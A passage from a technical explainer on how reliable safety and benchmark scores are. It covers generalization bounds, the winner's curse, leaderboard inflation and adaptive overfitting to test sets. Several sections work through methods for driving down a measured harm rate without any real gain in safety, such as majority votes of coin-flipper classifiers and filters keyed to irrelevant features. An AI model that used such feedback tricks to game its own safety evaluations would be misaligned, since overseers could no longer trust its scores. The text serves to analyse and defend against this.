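A different approach keeps the huge class but gives up the equal margin for all its members. The weighted union bound for infinite lists already did this, with a narrower margin for models near the top of the list. For networks, the usual weights come from description length. Fix a binary code before drawing the data, such that no model's code is the beginning of another's. If a model's code has b bits, give it the weight 2⁻ᵇ. These weights add up to at most 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ every model's true risk exceeds its score by at most

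t = √( (b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

| Length of description | Margin with 1,000 prompts | Margin with 500,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 100 bits | 19.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 bits | 59.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 10,000 bits | vacuous | 8.3 points |

With 1,000 prompts, any description longer than about 360 bytes gives a vacuous bound.

PAC-Bayes bounds (from "probably approximately correct") extend this to a model chosen at random. P is a probability distribution over models, called the prior, and has to be fixed before the data are drawn. The developer may then choose any distribution Q after seeing the data, for example a trained network with noise added to its weights. In one standard form,

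E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R̂] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q is a single model f, this distance is ln(1/P(f)), and the result is close to the description-length bound. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this method to obtain a non-vacuous bound for a small randomised network on handwritten digits, according to the survey in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025).

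A short description is not in itself a sign of a good model because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, changing the code can make any given model's description short or long. The theorem holds for any code fixed without looking at the data. A developer who designed the code after seeing the data could give the winning model a one-bit description.

### Bounds for language models

Early bounds for language models treated whole documents as the independent examples, because the tokens within a document depend on one another. Models have far more weights than training documents, so the first non-vacuous bounds required compressing the model more than a hundredfold. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) says this much compression cripples the model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*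 (Lotfi, Kuang, Amos and colleagues, 2024) instead bases its bounds on the much larger number of tokens, using a theorem for dependent sequences. Its bounds are non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

These works bound the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound by using the variation of the loss, and evaluated it on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights. In their typical case, a model has one weight for every 20 training tokens and 3 bits per weight after rounding. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the internal features it activates.

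| Source and model | Measured loss | Upper bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues, typical case | 2 nats | 3.8 nats | 11 nats |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension*, GPT-2 Small | 7.4 bits | 14.8 bits | 15.6 bits |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension*, Gemma-2B | 6.4 bits | 13.6 bits | 18.0 bits |

Nats and bits are units of logarithmic loss, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 7, while 3.8 nats corresponds to 1 in 45. All three bounds beat random guessing, the usual test for a non-vacuous bound, though the GPT-2 bound does so only narrowly. It used 200,000 examples, and with only 32,000 it rose to 20.1 bits, which is worse than guessing.

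No bound of this kind limits a harm rate. Suppose harmful requests and the replies to them make up one token in a million of the training text. Two models could differ by as much as 11 nats per token there and agree everywhere else, and their average losses would differ by only 0.000011 nats. One model could refuse every harmful request and the other comply with all of them, yet the difference in loss would be far smaller than the 1.8 nats of slack in the typical case. The token-level bounds also average over contexts from the training text, with only the next token newly drawn, whereas harm is a property of the whole reply a model writes to a new prompt. Developers also usually fine-tune a model before release, which produces a different model from the one in the bound. Compression also changes the model, and the LLaMA2 result, for instance, holds for versions compressed to 2 bits per weight.

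Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come much closer to what a safety evaluator needs, because they bound the share of tasks that a model gets right. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and treat it as fixed, so only the changes made by fine-tuning need a description. They train a large update with rewards from an automatic checker, then train a much smaller update to imitate the result and round its numbers to five levels. The penalty depends only on the final short description, however much searching came before it. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the accuracy measured with the smaller update and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model.

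The same theorem allows any bounded score, so a harm grader could replace the answer checker. The obstacle is the number of prompts, which ranged from about 439,000 to 2.5 million. In mathematics, with 456,000 prompts, the penalty for the description and the sampling of prompts was at least 7 points. With 1,000 prompts, the penalty for the same update would be about 150 points. The prompts must also be independent of the original model, which rules out public questions that were already in its pretraining data.

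### Training data and held-out prompts

The bounds for language models include such a large penalty because they use training data. Every weight may depend on the training examples, so the class or the prior has to cover every model that training could have produced from them. A held-out test set removes this problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a model is chosen independently of the evaluation prompts, the description-length penalty disappears and an ordinary Hoeffding margin remains, which is ±4.3 points on 1,000 prompts. Nagarajan and Kolter's example does not invalidate this margin, because a test set drawn after training will almost never be the reversed twin of the training set.

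A held-out bound must cover every model the developer could have selected using the test prompts, including any the developer would have arrived at if the scores had been different. For 50 finished checkpoints, the margin is still ±6.2 points, regardless of what other values their billions of weights could have taken.

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) apply description length to this situation. They imagine an expert referee who knew everything in the field up to when the test set was created and has been asleep since. A model's description is whatever this referee must be told to reproduce its result. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough for ImageNet, because momentum was familiar before the test set existed. "Use batch normalization" needs a full explanation, because it was invented later and researchers may have adopted it partly for its good test scores. The trained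 weights need no description if the recipe works from most random starting points.

Arora and Zhang count between 426 and 1,032 bits for ResNet-152, an image classifier with an error of 4.5% on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The resulting upper limits on its true error run from 7.4% to 9.5%. The range depends on how they count the bits in an English sentence and whether they treat AlexNet, an influential earlier model, as independent of the test set. They made these choices long after the test pictures were public, although the theorem strictly requires a code that does not depend on those pictures.

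A safety benchmark offers far less room. On 1,000 prompts, a description of 426 bits has a one-sided margin of 39 points.

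## How much does picking the best of a fixed list of models inflate its score?

Selection is mildest when the developer fixes the list of models before seeing any test results. The list might contain 50 checkpoints from each of 20 training runs with different random seeds, or one model for every combination in a grid of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). The developer runs every model on the same 1,000 prompts and publishes the one with the lowest harm rate. The union bound covers this case as long as k counts every model on the list, so k is 1,000 in the first example, not 20. The bound only limits how large the error could plausibly be, but for a fixed list an evaluator can also calculate how large it usually is.

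### The winner's curse

Each candidate's score is right on average, but the lowest of k scores is not. Let f* be the candidate with the lowest true risk and f̂ the one with the lowest score. The lowest score is never above the score of f*, which averages R(f*), and the true risk of f̂ is never below R(f*). Therefore

E[R̂(f̂)] ≤ R(f*) ≤ E[R(f̂)]

so the published harm rate is, on average, too low. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the highest bidder tended to be the company that had most overestimated the oil.

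The curse is worst when the candidates are equally good. Suppose that all k have the same true risk R and that their errors are independent. Each score is then roughly R + s · Zᵢ, where s = √(R(1 − R)/n) is the standard error and Zᵢ follows a standard bell curve. By symmetry, the average inflation is s times the expected maximum of the Zᵢ. For any positive λ,

exp(λ · E[max Zᵢ]) ≤ E[exp(λ · max Zᵢ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λZᵢ)] = k · exp(λ²/2)

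The first inequality holds because the exponential function is convex, and the second because the largest of k positive terms is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max Zᵢ] ≤ (ln k)/λ + λ/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln k), which gives

E[max Zᵢ] ≤ √(2 ln k)

For independent errors, the maximum does grow at about this rate. The chance that one Zᵢ exceeds z is roughly exp(−z²/2), so about k · exp(−z²/2) of them exceed z. This number falls below one near z = √(2 ln k). For lists of realistic length, the average maximum is somewhat lower than the formula gives, as the table shows for a true rate of 50% and 1,000 prompts.

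| Candidates | Average maximum, in standard errors | √(2 ln k) | Average inflation | Inflation exceeded in 5% of draws | One-sided union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.4 points | 4.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 4.0 points | 5.2 points | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 5.1 points | 6.1 points | 7.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 7.7 points | 8.4 points | 9.2 points |

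For example, suppose a moderation classifier labels prompts as harmful or harmless by tossing a coin, so its true accuracy is 50%. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the best of 100 such classifiers will score about 54% on average, and the best of 1,000 about 55%. A single such classifier reaches 55% in fewer than one in a thousand tests, so a reader who saw only the best score would reasonably conclude that the classifier had learned something. On 1,000 new prompts, it would average 50%.

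The inflation is smaller when the candidates differ in quality. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two models tested on 500 tasks. If their true accuracies are 50% and 50.5%, the worse model wins 43% of the time, and the winning score is 1.2 points too high on average. If the better model's accuracy is 60% instead, it almost always wins, and the average inflation is less than a hundredth of a point.

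### Average inflation and the guarantee

The same derivation works for any loss between 0 and 1 if Hoeffding's lemma replaces the bell curve. The average inflation is then at most √(ln k/(2n)), while the one-sided union bound is √((ln k + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). The extra ln(1/δ), with δ = 0.05, gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence instead of a bound on the average. For coin-flippers this term adds little, and the union bound is only about a percentage point above the 95th percentile of the winner's inflation.

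The difference is much larger at low harm rates. The best of the 50 checkpoints from earlier scored 5%. If all 50 had the same true harm rate and failed independently, that score would typically come from a true rate of about 6.7%. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound together only guarantee that the rate is at most 11.2%. Most of this difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality is loose at low harm rates.

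An evaluator can avoid this waste by using exact binomial probabilities in the union bound. A 5% chance of error split evenly across 50 models leaves 0.1% for each. The evaluator then finds the true rate at which a single model would have only a 0.1% chance of giving 50 or fewer harmful replies, which is about 7.5%. The guarantee still holds with 95% confidence for any choice among the 50.

### Why similar models inflate less

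These averages apply to candidates that fail independently, but checkpoints from one training run usually fail on many of the same prompts. If all the candidates were copies of one model, their scores would be identical and picking the best would not inflate its score.

To see what happens in between, split the noise in each score into a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part comes from drawing a test set that is unusually easy or hard for all of them. It moves every score equally, so it does not affect which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero over many draws. Only the rest contributes to the winner's curse. Let η be the share of prompts on which two candidates have the same loss, and suppose that η is the same for every pair and that all the candidates have the same true risk. The difference between two scores then has variance (1 − η)/n, half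 of which comes from each candidate, so

average inflation ≈ cₖ · √((1 − η)/(2n))

where cₖ is the average maximum in standard errors. If 50 checkpoints with a true harm rate of 5% failed independently, any two would agree on 90.5% of prompts, and the best score would be about 1.5 points too low. If they agree on 98% of prompts, the inflation falls to about 0.7 points.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) measured this agreement for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures, compared with the 62% expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were independent. By the formula above, this would reduce the winner's curse by a little over a third. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the pictures and wrong on another 4.7%.

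They then ran a hyperparameter search, training 320 networks with settings drawn at random from a fixed grid. They saved ten checkpoints of each network and kept the 1,235 checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy. These also agreed with each other far more often than expected from their accuracies.

### The similarity-cover bound

Mania and colleagues also turn agreement into a guarantee. Their bound relies on a similarity cover, a set of reference models chosen so that each candidate has one reference with a true risk no higher than its own and another with a true risk no lower. Both references must agree with the candidate on at least a share η of the prompt population. If N is the size of the smallest such cover, then for k candidates fixed in advance,

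P(Δ ≥ t) ≤ 2N · exp(−nt²/2) + 2k · exp(−(nt/4) · ln(1 + t/(4(1 − η))))

where Δ is the largest gap between score and true risk, as before. The proof compares each candidate with a reference. If the candidate's score is off by t, either the reference's score is off by at least t/2, or the difference between the two scores is off by at least t/2. Hoeffding's inequality limits the first possibility, and the union bound for it runs over only the N references. The other possibility still needs a term for each of the k candidates, but these terms are tiny when η is close to 1, because two models that rarely disagree cannot easily get very different scores.

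However, splitting t in half widens the margin considerably. With δ = 0.05, even a cover of a single model gives a wider margin than the plain union bound unless the list has more than 64,000 candidates. For their numerical results, Mania and colleagues therefore calculate the probabilities directly and look for the best way to split t.

"Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse" calculates how many models a developer could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures while keeping every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound allows about 550. Using exact binomial probabilities instead, and assuming an accuracy of 75.6%, the average of the 66 classifiers studied, the union bound allows 257,397. Accounting for the 85% agreement between classifiers allows about four times as many again. Exact probabilities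 therefore raise the limit far more than similarity does in this calculation.

The calculation uses only the agreement between pairs of models. Mania and colleagues also try a stronger assumption, that some pictures are easy for every model and that the models make independent mistakes on the rest. Under this assumption, the number of testable models rises to about 100 million. Real classifiers do not fit it exactly, because they also tend to fail together on the harder pictures. Mania and colleagues expect that this would make the true number even larger.

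Models in other fields may not be as similar to each other as image classifiers are. A safety evaluator with per-prompt results can measure directly how often the candidate models agree.

### Correcting a whole leaderboard

On a public leaderboard, the models differ in ability and some pairs agree more than others, so a formula with a single η is too crude. Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation from the results themselves. Their data form a table with one row for each task and one column for each model. They apply a bootstrap, a method that treats the available tasks as the population and repeatedly draws new samples from them:

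1. Draw m tasks at random with replacement, where m is smaller than the total number N. Keep every model's result on each task drawn.
2. Average each model's results on these tasks and find the winner.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract the same model's score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/N), since the smaller samples are noisier than the full benchmark.

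The result is the estimated inflation of the top score. The same steps give a correction for every other rank.

An ordinary bootstrap draws N tasks each time. This works badly when models are nearly tied, because it treats small differences in their observed scores as real when they may be mostly luck. In a smaller sample of m tasks, the noise is larger than these differences, so nearly tied models change places about as often as equally good models would. If m is too small, however, the noise also hides real differences. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, rounded down, which is 268 tasks when N is 500.

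Xu and colleagues prove that the bias remaining after the correction shrinks faster than 1/√N, assuming a fixed set of models, tasks drawn independently from one distribution, and scores between 0 and 1. The models' scores on the same task may be correlated in any way. The proof also assumes that the models fall into groups, with exactly equal true scores within each group and clear gaps between groups, which they acknowledge is an idealisation.

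Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks of coding, customer service, instruction following and similar abilities. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The largest correction was for a set of only 50 instruction-following tasks.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software issues, had 173 entries in the February 2026 snapshot that Xu and colleagues used. Two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, and correcting for the winner's curse reduced both to 78.3%. Because of the tie, this 0.90-point adjustment is an average over the first two ranks. The adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points, or 1.91 with much smaller resamples. During 2025 the benchmark's record rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not clearly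 separate the top 13 systems. If 13 equally good systems had failed independently, the winner's curse would have been about 3 points, so similarity between the systems probably removed much of it.

The correction was tested on 14 benchmarks by splitting each in half at random, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's average error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the average error fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points. But the typical error for a single winner (the root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction removes most of the bias but little of the sampling noise, so a corrected score still needs a margin of error. It can also overcorrect when the leader is clearly ahead.

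A larger benchmark reduces the inflation, but slowly. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to cut the average inflation to half a point.

### Variants that never appear on the leaderboard

The bootstrap can only correct for models in the table. If a developer tests 27 variants and lists one, the other 26 columns are missing, and the correction will usually be too small.

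*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous replies. A statistical model converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected comparisons from the site and asked the anonymous models who had built them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google, but acknowledge that this method may misattribute some models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

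Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. They simulated the gain from testing many variants too, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

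LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The company says that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also says that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Particle.news' *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns* reports that Google DeepMind also disputed some of the study's numbers.

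The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the main statistical objection, arguing that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with luck. A developer who tests 20 different variants may find one that really is better, which would justify a higher score. Only the part of the gain due to luck is a winner's curse. LMArena simulated identical variants and found that the best of 50 would gain about 11 points from luck alone after 3,000 votes.

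Calculating the winner's curse gives a figure of about this size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points on the Arena's scale, so the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 14 points. The gain is larger with fewer votes. If the margins of 20 points on Cohere's two copies are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical variants with the same margins would gain about 21 points. Luck alone can therefore move a model past several competitors, but it does not explain a gain of 100 points.

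LMArena also replied that developers do not choose which score to disclose, because the leaderboard shows only the score of the model they release, according to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*. The bias remains, because a developer who sees the scores of all 27 variants before choosing which one to release is also choosing which score the public will see.

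Meta's case involved more than luck. The Decoder reports that Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the Arena, and that the unoptimised version did much worse there. The optimised version may really have been better at winning Arena votes, so its high score could have been accurate for the Arena but misleading about the model Meta released.

LMArena's strongest reply is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release. These votes were not used to choose the model, so they are unbiased. Combining 2,000 votes from before the choice with 2,000 from after it halves the inflation. LMArena said that when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. A safety benchmark with 1,000 fixed prompts has no comparable source of fresh data.

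## What changes when each new model depends on earlier test scores?

Few teams test a fixed list of models. A team might measure a harm rate of 8%, add some refusal training, measure 6%, and then try something else. This process is adaptive, meaning that later models depend on earlier results from the same test set. With different prompts, the first model might have scored 5%, and the team would have built a different second model or none. The union bound for a list of two models no longer applies, because the team chose the second model after drawing the test prompts and seeing the first score.

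### A tree of possible models

A bound can still hold if it covers every model the team could have reached. Suppose the team starts with model A and learns only whether its measured harm rate is at most 5%. If so, the team next tries B, a more helpful model. If not, it tries C, a more cautious one. The team tests only two models, and the prompts determine whether the second is B or C. But the set of A, B and C does not depend on the prompts, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each model and the union bound covers all three.

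Over more trials the plan grows into a tree. The first model is at the root, each possible result of a trial is a branch, and each node holds the model that the team would build after one particular history of results. Since the history is given, the model at each node is fixed before the draw. The actual results pick out one path through the tree, and the published model lies somewhere on it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply the union bound to all the nodes of such a tree. If there are N nodes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the tree has a score within

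t = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

of its true risk. This is the formula for a finite class, with N in place of k. The relevant class is the set of possible outputs of the whole development process, and the k models that the team actually tested may be a tiny part of it.

The tree's size can be worked out without drawing the tree or knowing the team's strategy, because it depends only on the number of trials and the number of different results each trial can have. Whoever runs the test usually knows both. For a developer with a fixed strategy who sees exact scores on n prompts, Mania and colleagues count up to (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ possible models at the k-th trial, one for each sequence of earlier scores.

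The argument also applies beyond harm rates. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) consider any analysis that would mislead with probability at most β on fresh data, such as a significance test. If everything the analyst has learned from the data so far fits into b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible histories, and the analysis misleads with probability at most 2ᵇ · β.

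For scores, Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, states the bound directly in bits of feedback. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + √( ((b + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

where b is the total feedback over all trials. The extra 1 allows for nodes at every depth of the tree, of which there are at most 2ᵇ⁺¹. For a fixed list, the margin grows with the square root of ln k. Here it grows with the square root of the number of bits, and each trial supplies at least one. Gallego applies the formula to a search in which language models wrote GPU programs over ten rounds, with three test configurations. Certifying the result to within a tenth of the score's range would take about 530 configurations if each round returned one bit, and about 67,000 with the detailed feedback that the models received.

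### The developer's own randomness

The bound for a single model already covers random starting weights, because they are independent of the test prompts. In adaptive development, chance also affects what the team tries next, since people act on hunches and a language model that proposes candidates samples its words at random. The same history of results can therefore lead to many different models, and the tree may seem to need a branch for each.

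The bound holds with the same margin even if the developer makes random choices. We can treat those choices as if the developer made them all before anyone drew the prompts. For any particular outcome of the choices, the tree is fixed and has N nodes, and the prompts are still i.i.d. because the choices are independent of them. The bound therefore fails with probability at most δ for every outcome, and so with probability at most δ overall. Mathematicians call this step conditioning on the randomness.

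However, the envelope must not contain any information about the test prompts. If a developer has read the prompts, or the model's pretraining data included them, the developer has information that the count of feedback leaves out. For example, a developer who has the prompts can build the filter that refuses only exact copies of them without any feedback. The margins below hold only if feedback is the developer's sole source of information about the test set.

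### What 100 trials cost under different kinds of feedback

Suppose a developer tests up to 100 models on 1,000 prompts, learns only whether each model passes, and stops at the first pass. Another trial happens only if every earlier model has failed, so the tree of possible trials is a single sequence of 100 models. The list is in effect fixed, even if the developer builds each model only after the previous one has failed. With N = 100, ln(2N/δ) is 8.3, and the margin is √(8.3/2,000), or 6.4 points. A developer who sets no maximum number of trials can use the unequal weights described earlier for infinite lists, which give a margin of 8.2 points for a model that first passes on the hundredth trial.

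If the developer continues after a pass, every trial gives one bit of information that can guide the choice of the next model. The bit could also record whether the new model beat the best one so far. Each result doubles the number of possible next models. After 100 results, counting the model built after the last one, N is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰, or 2¹⁰¹ − 1. The natural logarithm of N is 70.0. Adding ln(2/δ) gives 73.7, so the margin is √(73.7/2,000), or 19.2 points.

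An exact score on 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values, from 0 harmful replies to 1,000. After 100 trials the tree has about 1,001¹⁰⁰ nodes. Since ln 1,001 is about 6.91, the numerator is 100 × 6.91 + 3.7, or 694.7, and the margin is 58.9 points.

Prompt-by-prompt results reveal far more than an exact score. One trial has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, and ln 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is 693. A model that the developer builds after seeing these results once therefore has a margin of 59.0 points, about the same as after 100 exact scores. The margins are similar because an exact score carries at most about 10 bits, so 100 of them carry about as much information as 1,000 individual marks.

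Many automated searches give an intermediate kind of feedback. Suppose a developer tests ten candidates, makes ten variants of the winner, and continues for ten rounds. If the developer uses only the identity of each winner, every round has ten possible results and the tree has 10 + 10² + … + 10¹⁰ nodes.

| Feedback | Models in the tree | Margin with 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for ±4.3 points |
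|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 100 | ±6.4 points | 2,200 |
| Winner of each of ten rounds of ten | 10¹⁰ | ±11.6 points | 7,300 |
| One bit after each of 100 trials | 3 × 10³⁰ | ±19.2 points | 20,000 |
| 100 scores rounded to a whole percentage | 3 × 10²⁰⁰ | ±48.2 points | 126,000 |
| 100 exact scores | 10³⁰⁰ | ±58.9 points | 347,000 |
| One look at results prompt by prompt | 10³⁰¹ | ±59.0 points | No number is enough |

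No number of prompts is enough in the last row because each additional prompt also adds one bit of feedback. As n grows, the margin approaches √(ln 2 / 2), or 58.9 points. A larger benchmark does help with exact scores, but on 1,000 prompts the margin passes 100 points after about 290 trials. With one bit of feedback per trial, it passes 100 points after about 2,900 trials.

The same model can also appear many times in the tree, in which case N overstates the size of the class. The uniform bound for the class, which holds however the developer chooses a model, may then be narrower. For example, a developer might search a grid of 10,000 hyperparameter settings, with the random seeds fixed in advance and no test prompts in the training data. The search can return only 10,000 different models, so its margin is ±8.0 points, whatever feedback it uses. A developer can use the smaller of the two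 counts, nodes in the tree or models in the class.

### A majority vote of coin-flippers

A margin of 19 points might only reflect a crude proof. A simple attack shows that most of it is needed. It uses the coin-tossing moderation classifiers from the previous section. In practice the coin would be a random-looking function of the prompt's text, so that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The developer proceeds as follows:

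1. Test k coin-flippers on the n labelled prompts.
2. Keep every classifier that scores above 50%, and invert every one that scores below, so that it says "harmful" where it said "harmless" and the reverse.
3. Publish a classifier that answers by majority vote of all k.

The standard error of a coin-flipper's score is 1/(2√n), or 1.58 points for 1,000 prompts. A score that follows a bell curve is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors from its mean, so the average distance from 50% is 1/√(2πn), or 1.26 points. Inverting the classifiers that score below 50% moves their scores the same distance above it, so each voter is right on a given test prompt with probability 51.26%.

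Now count +1 for each correct vote on that prompt and −1 for each wrong one. The average vote is 2/√(2πn), which equals √(2/(πn)), so the sum of k votes has mean k · √(2/(πn)). Its standard deviation is about √k, since the voters are independent of each other. The majority is right when the sum is positive. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

measured accuracy ≈ Φ( √(2k/(πn)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. For 100 trials z is 0.25 and the accuracy is 60%. For 1,000 trials z is 0.80 and the accuracy is 79%. On a new prompt the votes are still coin tosses that have nothing to do with the correct label, so the true accuracy stays at 50%.

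| Trials | Best single coin-flipper | Majority vote | True accuracy | Tree margin with one bit per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% | ±7.5 points |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% | ±19.2 points |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% | ±59.1 points |

When k is well below n, the attack inflates the score by about √(k/n)/π. Picking the best model from a fixed list inflates it by only about √(ln k/(2n)). Going from 100 trials to 1,000 therefore adds 1 point for a fixed list and 19 points under the attack. The attack uses one bit per trial, whether the score was above or below 50%. At 100 trials it gains just over half of what the tree bound allows, so no proof could lower that bound to the 6.4 points that apply to a fixed list.

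The developer can choose all 100 coin-flippers before the first test. The ordinary union bound then covers their scores, and with 95% confidence they are all within 6.4 points of 50%. Only the vote depends on the results, so a single adaptive step causes all the overfitting.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) make this point in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* with an example from ordinary statistics. An analyst has n samples, each with d attributes that are pure noise with mean zero and variance one. The analyst checks whether each attribute's average is positive or negative, then adds up the attributes with those signs, scaling the total to have variance one. The true mean of the result is zero, but on the sample it averages √(2d/(πn)). With 100 attributes and 1,000 samples, this is 0.25, the same z as in the vote.

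A developer who sees exact scores can do somewhat better by giving more weight to classifiers whose scores are further from 50%. This raises measured accuracy to about Φ(√(k/n)), which is 62% after 100 trials and 84% after 1,000. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that such a weighted vote is optimal for an attacker who tests random classifiers and then decides the answer to each prompt separately. The 59 points in the table for 100 exact scores are well above what this attack achieves.

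Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, each with one of two possible labels, and attackers have the prompts but not the correct labels. They could change a classifier's answer on one prompt at a time and learn each label from whether the score rises or falls. After 1,001 exact scores, including one for the original answers, they would know every label and could publish a classifier with a measured accuracy of 100%. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that attackers need fewer trials if they guess all the labels at random each time and reason jointly from the scores. For n labels, a number of trials of order n/log n is enough. If the test reports results for each prompt, one trial is enough, because a wrong answer reveals that the other label is correct.

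Mania and colleagues note that the coin-tossing attack resembles a real practice, selective ensembling, in which developers combine the models that did well on the test set. A team might similarly test 100 extra lines for a model's instructions one at a time, and combine those that lowered the measured harm rate. If the lines only shuffle which prompts get harmful replies, each successful line lowered the rate only because of the particular test prompts, and the combination can accumulate these chance reductions.

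### A harm rate that falls without any gain in safety

The vote needs classifiers that can be inverted. Gallego proves a similar result for programs that can behave differently on different inputs, using feedback that shows only which of two candidates scored better. His construction is easy to apply to a harm rate.

Suppose a model complies with every harmful request. Its developer sorts all possible prompts into 200 equally likely groups by some irrelevant feature, such as a number computed from the letters of the text, and arranges the groups in 100 pairs. For each pair, the developer compares a filter that refuses one group with a filter that refuses the other, and learns which has the lower harm rate. This reveals which group contains more test prompts. The final filter refuses that group in every pair.

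The final filter refuses exactly half of the prompt population, so its true harm rate is 50%. On the test set, each pair contains ten prompts on average, and its two groups differ by about 2.5. The filter lets through the smaller group, which is about 3.75 prompts per pair, or 375 in all, so its measured harm rate is about 37.5%. With 100 bits of feedback, the developer has lowered the measured rate to 12.5 points below the true rate, compared with the 19 points that the tree bound allows.

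Gallego's theorem shows that the inflation from such comparisons grows at least in proportion to √(b/n), where b is the number of bits. The upper bound in feedback bits grows at the same rate, so only its constant could be improved. The filter does not use the content of the prompts, and a person reading its code would find it absurd. A large network can depend on equally irrelevant features without anyone noticing, although the theorem does not establish how often training on benchmark feedback leads to this.

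### Why hiding the test set is not enough

Some evaluators keep their prompts secret and give developers only a score for each model they submit. Secrecy stops developers from training on the prompts or listing exact copies of them, and a margin based on the count of feedback would not be valid without it. But it does not prevent either attack above, because neither requires the developer to see a test prompt or label. The coin-flippers and the grouping rule are defined for every possible text, so the evaluator can run them on the hidden prompts and return the scores.

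Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard like those run by Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. The public score used 4,000 of the 12,000 labels. Their attacker submitted random answers, discarded the submissions that scored worse than chance, and took the majority vote of the rest. As submissions accumulated, the vote's public score kept improving, while its error on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. The attacker did not need to know which labels counted. Discarding the bad submissions makes the attack a little weaker than inverting them. By the derivation above, 400 submissions scored on 4,000 labels would bring the vote's measured accuracy to about 57% with discarding and 60% with inverting.

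Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still inflates scores at the √(k/n) rate if the rounding error is at most 1/√n, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 prompts. An evaluator who hides the prompts and publishes harm rates to the nearest percent is therefore still vulnerable to the attack.

### Tests with more than two answers

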